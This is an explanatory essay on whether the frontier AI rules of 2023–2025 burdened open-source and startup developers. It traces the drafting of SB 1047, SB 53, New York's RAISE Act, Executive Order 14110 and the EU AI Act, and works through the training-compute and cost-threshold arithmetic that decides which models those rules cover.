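# Did the Frontier AI Rules of 2023–2025 Burden Open-Source and Startup Developers?

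## The rules and the charge against them

Frontier AI rules are laws and executive measures aimed at the largest and most capable AI models, regardless of how people use them. Between 2023 and 2025, the United States, the European Union, California and New York all wrote or proposed such rules. Most call for developers to assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, and to tell the government or the public what they have done to prevent one. Investors, startups and open-source groups objected that the rules would fall hardest on small companies and on developers who give their models away. The sponsors answered that the duties would apply only to a few very large companies.

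### Compute, weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust as they work through text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it tracks cost fairly well and capability somewhat less well. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

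Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, such as a company's support tickets. It usually takes far less compute than the original training. By the rule of thumb, training the same 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/150,000 of the compute used in the original run. Developers also change what a model can do without changing its weights, by connecting it to tools or building it into other software.

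An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. An open-source model, in the stricter sense, also has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Each law sets its own conditions for calling a model open source. Meta's Llama models are open-weight but not open-source in the stricter sense, because their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. People on both sides of the 2024 debate mostly used "open source" for either kind.

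A startup that wants to build on a large model can pay for access to one that stays on its developer's servers, or it can download weights that a larger firm has released. Downloading takes more engineering work, but the startup avoids the cost of the original training run, can fine-tune as it likes, and keeps a working model if the developer later raises prices or changes its plans. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm often called a16z, told California's legislators that startups rely on open models, citing lower prices and wider access. A startup that downloads weights still depends on the larger firm's willingness to release the next model.

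### The rules and where they stand in December 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Among other things, it required companies training models above a compute threshold to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have put those reports on a regular schedule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule.

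One chapter of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Its duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. All providers must supply some documentation, with exceptions for certain open-source releases. The Act presumes that models trained with a much higher level of compute pose "systemic risk", and providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

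State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill still matters more here than any other text because critics made the charge against it at greater length than against any rule now in force.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, whose main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 (La Nación, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The law applies to "frontier developers", who train models above a compute threshold, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones, who also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while public bodies check the claims. The law may change. In November 2026 the governor's office published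 recommendations that include state baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are only proposals, but a law that covered literally all AI companies would remove the size limit on which the sponsors have based their defence.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a softer text that cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). An amendment of 27 March 2026 gave the law the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already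 opened a registration portal for large developers, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois has since enacted a similar law that also starts in January 2027 and adds independent audits (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*).

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. A ten-year moratorium on such laws was in a budget bill until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on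 a statement that some state laws conflict with federal regulation. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted on 29 November.

The bill closest to displacing SB 53 and the RAISE Act is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of the two state laws. An earlier draft by the same pair would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). After the Democrats won the House in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).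 As of 2 December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged other statutes in court. It sued in April 2026 to stop a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on it. xAI is also contesting a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block that law, and xAI has appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. SB 53 remains in force, and New York is keeping to its planned effective date.

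### The changing text of SB 1047

Much of the disagreement over SB 1047 comes from people describing different drafts. Legislators amended the bill on at least nine dates between March and August 2024, according to Legiplex, a legislative tracking service. Early on, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with power to charge fees. The analysis *SB 1047* by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) gives the fullest account of the June text, and Tech Policy Press has the best short list of the August changes.

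| Date in 2024 | Stage | State of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | Compute threshold, but no minimum training cost |
| 20 March to 21 May | Senate committees, then passage by 32 to 1 | Developers could claim a "limited duty exemption" |
| 5 and 20 June | Assembly privacy committee | Exemption gone; $100 million cost test for newly trained models; separate compute threshold for fine-tuned ones; outside audits from 2028 |
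| 3 July | Assembly judiciary committee | Frontier Model Division and perjury provision still in place |
| 19 and 22 August | Assembly floor | Division gone; civil penalties in place of criminal ones for perjury; "reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance"; narrower enforcement before harm occurs; new threshold to protect startups that fine-tune |
| 28 and 29 August | Final passage, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate | Text that Newsom vetoed on 29 September |

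The date of a complaint matters because the bill changed. A June warning about criminal penalties at least referred to an existing provision, but legislators had replaced that text by September. Y Combinator sent its letter in June, and Wiener answered it on 1 July. Andreessen Horowitz wrote on 2 August, thirteen days before the appropriations committee sent the bill forward with changes that met several of the firm's objections. The AI Alliance issued its statement when a veto was already in prospect, so the statement cannot be excused or dismissed as a comment on an outdated draft.

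### The charge and the reply

The complaint predates SB 1047. Soon after Biden's order, Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios that parts of it, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that established firms shape the rules to keep rivals out. The suspicion had some basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Washington to adopt a licensing regime, which open-source developers expected to exclude many of them. But the order's provision on open models only instructed a federal agency to study their risks and benefits and recommend actions, so Horowitz was objecting mainly to where such a study might lead.

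In June 2024 the startup accelerator Y Combinator sent California's legislators a letter that roughly 140 AI startups also signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes its main points. The signatories argued that the people who misuse a model should be responsible for the misuse, and that a developer cannot foresee every application. They also warned that software developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", and that a "kill switch" requirement would threaten open-source AI.

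Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its August letter that SB 1047 would reach "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way". A "covered model" was one large and costly enough to fall under the bill. The firm added that growth in training compute would soon bring many startups over the thresholds, and that startups would have to pay outside lawyers for work that large companies do in-house. It disclosed that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI firms.

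The AI Alliance is a coalition that IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other organisations, including Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It said the burdens on open-source development would "limit startups' access to advanced models" and push them towards proprietary systems. Startups could lose that access even if the law did not apply to them.

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill covered models costing more than $100 million to train, which meant "only large labs, not startups", and that those labs had already promised to do the safety testing it required. He added that perjury requires a knowing lie, so nobody could go to prison for an honest mistake, and that the shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's control. He also argued that any developer, large or small, could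 already face a lawsuit over harm from its model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that the state's civil code does make people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill in June, agreed with Wiener. It called the requirements "not onerous" and denied that they would create exorbitant costs for startups training large models. But Wiener's letter simplified the bill and, like his opponents' letters, is no substitute for the text. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs", whereas the June text, as the committee summarized it, also allowed remedies for an imminent risk to public safety.

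Prominent AI researchers took both sides, so the dispute was not simply industry against everyone else. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed it. Anthropic, a developer known for its emphasis on safety, had held back its support, and its chief executive said it was too early for this kind of regulation. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that he agreed with the aim of making developers accountable, but pointed out that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models. A cost test can therefore cover an organisation with almost no revenue.

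The argument has since moved to the differences between states' rules. Keith reported that Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said at a panel on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent requirements could weigh particularly on smaller businesses. His example, however, was online age verification, and a small business has to deal with those laws whether or not it trains AI models.

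### What would have to be true

"The rules will crush small and open developers" is really several claims, and they need different evidence. Taken apart, the charge has five premises.

1. **Small developers are above the thresholds.** Andreessen Horowitz argued that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and that more models would cross the compute line each year. Wiener's whole reply depends on the opposite.
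2. **Those who modify a model are covered.** If changing a downloaded model "in any way" makes someone answerable under the law, the size of the original training run protects nobody downstream.
3. **Released weights bring unbearable liability.** A developer who publishes weights cannot watch what strangers do with them or switch off their copies. If the law holds the developer responsible anyway, publishing becomes reckless.
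4. **The paperwork is ruinous.** Safety protocols, audits and signed certifications cost money, and a company with ten employees feels that cost more than one with ten thousand. The prison claim belongs here too, since it arose from a certification that developers had to sign.
5. **Startups lose the models they build on.** Larger firms might stop releasing weights because of the rules. Andreessen Horowitz added the case of a court ordering a developer to shut down a model on which other businesses rely.

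The first four complaints describe a direct burden, meaning a duty or liability that the law places on the small or open developer itself. They also depend on one another. Heavy paperwork, for example, directly harms a startup only if the startup is above a threshold or is responsible for a model it has modified. Liability for released weights needs separate treatment because the company releasing them may be a large open developer, such as Meta, rather than a small one.

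The loss of models is an indirect burden on startups because it results from another developer's decision. It could happen even if startups had no forms to file, so Wiener's answer that startups "aren't covered" does not address it. It is also harder to test than coverage. A statute's definitions settle most questions of coverage, but judging whether Meta or a rival would have published its next model under a different law requires evidence of what developers released, and why, before and after the rules took effect.

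## Compute thresholds and the models above them

The first premise of the argument that these rules burdened small developers is that their models are above the compute thresholds. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the same number. The EU has two lower thresholds, one for general-purpose models and one for models that it presumes to pose systemic risk.

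| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim test | More than 10^26, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| SB 1047, final text | More than 10^26 | Minimum training cost |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue test for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Revenue test, as in SB 53 |
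| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than about 10^23 | Able to generate language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 | None, but the provider can contest the presumption |

### How the tests work

The executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" in one section and set the reporting test in another. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's full text in the Federal Register, describes such a model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards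 against misuse. Small developers could reasonably have worried about this definition because it depends partly on what other people might later do to a model.

The reporting duty used compute thresholds instead of that definition. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. These thresholds applied regardless of how many parameters a model had or whether it was dangerous. Commerce never finalized a replacement, so they remained in effect for as long as the order lasted.

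The same section of the order also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve well under the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

The EU's figures are presumptions. Under the Act, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 10^23 figure comes from European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, rather than from the Act itself. The guidelines are meant to help developers judge whether a model has the "significant generality" that the Act's definition requires. That definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the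 market, however large they are.

### Estimating a model's compute

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token is enough to compare a model's training compute with these thresholds. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

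| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^12) | 1.2 × 10^22 | Under every line |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 7.2 × 10^23 | General-purpose model in the EU; under the other lines for language models |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk model in the EU; under every US line |

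The smallest of these models would need more than 8,000 times as much compute to reach the American threshold, and the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 140 times as much. Even Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2024, used 38% of the compute set as SB 1047's threshold.

"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation should use the number of active parameters instead of the total. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates 104 billion, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of 27.

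The estimate also covers only the main training run. Developers increasingly use compute for further training afterwards, so a model that appears to be just under a threshold may exceed it once that training is included. This matters little for a startup with a small model of its own. The few companies close to a threshold are more affected, but they have their own records and do not need to guess.

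### The models above the lines

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of training compute. When Biden signed his order in October 2023, the only model on its list above 10^25 was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. By the time EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December, companies had announced three more: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Inflection-2, from the startup Inflection AI. None of these came near 10^26.

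In October 2024, just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) still included no model that its researchers believed to be above 10^26 operations. As far as anyone outside the laboratories could tell, the bill would not have covered any existing model on the day it passed. Its sponsors were legislating for the next generation of models, which Epoch expected to exceed that threshold in 2024 or 2025.

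The fullest count, by Epoch AI, dates from June 2025, the month New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. It listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19 of them. Epoch had estimates above 10^26 for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). It called the second estimate speculative and put the likely range at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Claude Opus 4 may have been above or below 10^26.

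These numbers are uncertain because many developers do not disclose how much compute they used, and Epoch often has to estimate it from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no compute figure. Epoch included them mostly because their developers had the hardware and the models' results suggested a large enough training run. It could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list.

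Three of the 33 models had downloadable weights at the time: Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. All three were above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below the American one, so the heavier European duties applied to open developers at this scale, while the American rules, in force or proposed, did not.

Startups are harder to count because the term is so broad. Six of the 12 developers were venture-backed companies founded since 2015, but three of those were OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The others were Inflection, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Critics of the EU threshold can fairly cite Mistral, which was founded in April 2023 and whose first large model, by Epoch's estimate, passed 10^25 less than a year later. xAI, also founded in 2023, was about two years old when it became the first company known to have crossed the American threshold. But it had already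 raised billions of dollars, and few people concerned about startups struggling to comply with California's rules would have had it in mind.

Far more models exceed the 10^23 FLOP threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put at least 324 models above it. In Epoch AI's 2024 database, almost half of the models of this size had downloadable weights, and most of those used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The premise that small and open developers are above the threshold is therefore true of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, though the duties that apply there are the Act's lighter ones.

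Less information is public for 2026. An Epoch AI summary that includes data from July 2026 lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. The leading laboratories have since released many models without publishing their compute, and OpenAI and Google very probably also have models above 10^26. Nobody can give an exact count of models above that level from public information.

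The more useful evidence from 2026 concerns two open-weight models from startups, released a day apart. Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati (Fortune, 2026), released Inkling on 15 July. According to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the model has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, just over the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 and about a ninth of the American threshold. The margin is too small for an outsider to be sure that Inkling exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but it is far above the general-purpose threshold, and Thinking Machines Lab (2026) published a summary of the model's training data for the EU market on the day of release.

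Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 the next day and released the weights ten days later. Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available. With 104 billion active parameters, it would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens and 10^26 after about 160 trillion, more than three times what Inkling used. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as Thinking Machines used for Inkling, the total would be about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Two years after the fight over SB 1047, some of the most ambitious open models from startups probably count as systemic-risk models in Europe but fall well short of the compute thresholds in American laws.

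### Would growth have carried startups over the line?

Wiener's opponents argued that the low counts of 2024 would not last. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that at least three models already exceeded the bill's threshold, up from none 16 months earlier, and that the number would probably "at least triple within the year" because training compute was growing 4.1-fold annually. It concluded that the law would soon cover many startups.

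The threshold in that passage, 3 × 10^25 operations, applied to companies that fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. The threshold for a newly trained model was 10^26 operations, and no known model exceeded it.

The firm forecast well by its own measure. Epoch's later estimates put four of the models available in August 2024 above 3 × 10^25: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By June 2025 the count had tripled to 12 models at or above that level, including one that Meta was still training. But the 12 models came from six developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu. Most of the growth came from the same companies releasing more models.

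The argument is flawed because the growth rate describes the developers who do the most training. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in compute to increased spending. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year, while the cost of training the largest ones has grown 2.4-fold. Very roughly, a dollar buys twice as much training each year, and developers must spend more to achieve the rest of the growth.

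The 8-billion-parameter model in the table above used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If its developer increased compute 4.1-fold every year, it would cross 10^26 in three and a half years. If it kept its budget fixed and benefited only from cheaper computing, it would take about seven. Andreessen Horowitz also invoked Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. At that pace, the developer would need 14 years. A startup can cross the threshold much faster by raising an enormous amount of money, but its size is then a weak argument for exempting it.

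The firm's argument against fixed thresholds was stronger. It recalled the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. A threshold that nobody updates will eventually cover ordinary products, and forecasters expected many more models to exceed 10^26. In 2025, Epoch projected that about 10 notable models would exceed it by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its estimates for 2027 ranged from about 10 in a cautious scenario to about 80 in an aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) instead divided the total compute likely to be available for training among models. It forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and that 103 to 306 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

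It is too early to judge most of these forecasts, and secrecy about compute may make some impossible to judge. Epoch's 2024 prediction about the first model over 10^26 FLOP proved right when xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. The largest publicly known training runs have since grown more slowly. Fivefold annual growth from Grok-3 would have produced a run of about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, but Epoch's mid-2026 summary shows no run close to that size.

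Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers two explanations for the slowdown, based largely on Epoch's research. Companies did not have enough chips to spend months on one training run while also serving customers, and they had found that extra training on reasoning improved models more cheaply. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its initial training than GPT-4.5 had. Josh You of Epoch expected no new initial training run of 10^27 operations until 2027. If even the richest laboratories ran short of chips, it seems even less likely that early-stage startups were about to reach 10^26. However, new data centres may restart the trend, and a pause of a year or two does not justify leaving a threshold unchanged for ten years.

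Forecasts of this kind also count models rather than the developers who would have duties under the law. Two hundred models above 10^26 in 2030 might come from a hundred companies or from fifteen. A hundred companies would bear out Andreessen Horowitz's warning, while fifteen would mostly mean more filings by the firms Wiener was targeting.

### Who can move the line

Officials can raise an outdated threshold, but the same power usually lets them lower it too. This was the last part of Andreessen Horowitz's argument about thresholds. Under the text the firm reviewed, the new Frontier Model Division could change the definition of a covered model starting in January 2027, and the firm saw no guardrails on how the division could do so.

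Legislators changed this part of the bill later in August. The California Legislature's final version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold by regulation, with annual updates subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the minimum training cost, which was set in the statute and would have risen only with inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^24, models that cost less than that minimum to train would have remained exempt. If it had adopted no regulation, the original threshold of 10^26 would have remained in place.

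The complaint about unchecked discretion would have applied better to the executive order. Biden told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis", with no cost test and no lower limit on the thresholds it could set. Commerce never finished defining the conditions, so the risk remained theoretical.

SB 53 gives officials less power to change its definitions. California's Department of Technology must review them every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

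The European Commission has the widest powers of any body enforcing these rules today. It can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through secondary legislation, and it can designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A European startup with a model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has good reason to expect to stay out of the heavier category, but this isn't guaranteed.

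### The clause on similar performance

Critics of SB 1047 would have had a much stronger case against its early drafts. The version of 20 March 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well as those models on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The bill did not yet set a minimum training cost.

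Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If they need a third as much each year as the year before, a model as good as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 by 2026, roughly what Thinking Machines used for Inkling. The effective threshold would have fallen every year without any official changing it, and the developers most exposed would have been those who made the best use of a small budget.

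Epoch tested its own method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores alone. It estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V2 model with 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. A performance test might therefore have treated DeepSeek as though it had used more than four times as much compute as it did. The March text also required developers to assess a covered model's safety before training began, so they would have had to make this judgement before the model had any benchmark scores.

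The wording also left the standard of comparison unclear. According to a footnote in the committee's analysis, the phrase "in 2024" had stayed in the definition by mistake, and Wiener had agreed to remove it. Under that phrase, developers would have compared their models with what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2024. Removing it would presumably have let the standard rise as training methods improved, making it less burdensome for small developers but even harder to predict.

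People who said in the spring of 2024 that SB 1047 might cover a clever startup with a modest budget were reading the text correctly. The clause that made this possible is not in the bill that the legislature passed in August and the governor later vetoed. That version covered a newly trained model only if it met both the compute and the cost tests.

### The governor's opposite objection

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected to judging models by size at all, rather than arguing that the bill's threshold was too low. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

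The best example for his side comes from biology. ESM3, a protein-design model made by the startup EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk, because the Act lets officials consider a model's capabilities and its types of input and output. This is a legal argument about one model, not evidence that ESM3 has helped anyone do harm. But a test based on 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP alone would miss a type of model that many people worry about.

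Biden's order had dealt with this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This threshold was the American test most likely to apply to a small company, and ESM3 exceeded it about tenfold. It drew far less protest than SB 1047, perhaps because few companies train such models. SB 1047 had no equivalent, and neither does SB 53.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they work as a filter, since no one can test a model for dangerous capabilities until it has been built. New general abilities have also tended to appear in the largest models before smaller ones catch up. But the filter will miss a specialized model like ESM3, as well as smaller general models once training becomes efficient enough.

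Newsom's objection conflicts with Andreessen Horowitz's. The firm wanted fewer small developers to fall under the rules, while addressing the governor's concern would mean covering models from companies that SB 1047 left alone. Moving the threshold in either direction would make one of these problems worse. Newsom did not insist on his objection a year later, when he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and has no separate test for small models that might be dangerous.

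## Cost and revenue tests and the startups they covered

California and New York added dollar tests to the 10^26 threshold, mainly to keep smaller companies out. SB 1047 measured the computing cost of a single model, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed did much the same. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act measure a company's annual revenue instead. Some AI startups spend hundreds of millions of dollars before they sell anything, so a cost test can cover them when a revenue test would not.

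| Text | Money test |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | None |
| SB 1047, February to May 2024 | None |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | More than $100 million of compute for a newly trained model |
| SB 1047, final text | The same, plus more than $10 million of compute for a model made by fine-tuning a covered one |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | More than $100 million of compute for one model, and more than $100 million in total on such models |
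| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | None |
| SB 53, committee amendments of 16 July 2025 | More than $100 million in annual revenue |
| SB 53, final text, and RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| EU AI Act | None |

Under Biden's order and the EU Act, a developer's duties depend on the model, whatever the size of the firm. Even a company of five people would have had to report a model above the order's threshold. In Europe, the Commission may consider the estimated cost of training when it decides whether to designate a model as a systemic risk, along with energy use, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of California's July draft, lists these criteria. A recital in the EU Act calls for simpler ways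 for small firms to comply, but it does not exempt them from the duties.

### Pricing a training run

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to price a model's training at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began. Salaries, data and the cost of serving customers would not have counted. Developers would have used the market rate regardless of what they actually paid, even if they had their own cheap data centre or were a startup with free credits from a cloud provider.

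Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. This is roughly what NVIDIA's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, manages at 40% of its theoretical peak. Suppose also that it rents for $2 an hour. The cost of a model exactly at the compute threshold is then:

- 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour
- 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) = about 69 million chip-hours
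- 69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $139 million

At that price the cost test would have excluded nobody, because training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have cost more than $100 million. At about $1.44 an hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost $100 million. Below that price, a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP and still fall outside the bill.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Training that $100 million buys |
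|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

A faster chip at the same hourly price lowers the cost of training just as a cheaper chip does. If a dollar buys about twice as much training each year, as Epoch AI's data very roughly imply, a run that cost $139 million in one year would cost $69 million the next and $35 million the year after. The bill would therefore have covered fewer runs of any given size over time. Inflation adjustments, due to start in 2026, would also have raised the $100 million threshold slightly.

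The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured critics in June 2024 that the $100 million figure was "baked into the definition". Technological progress on its own makes training cheaper, so a fixed dollar limit becomes more generous to startups without any vote. Andreessen Horowitz drew nearly the opposite conclusion, calling the figure "largely meaningless at current rates of technological development".

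The bill's final text did not specify which market prices to average in the cost test, and cloud companies charge much less for long reservations than for hourly use. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 76 million chip-hours. It would cost $92 million at $1.20 an hour, which would exempt it, but $115 million at $1.50, which would bring it under the bill. The bill left the cost assessment to the developer, provided that it was reasonable, so a company near the threshold would have wanted a lawyer's opinion to be sure it was exempt.

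The test would also have favoured efficient developers regardless of size. Chips such as the H100 perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the bill counted both kinds equally. A company that trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic could have paid perhaps half as much for the same number of operations. Google or Meta could have used these savings to exempt a model from the bill, just as a startup could.

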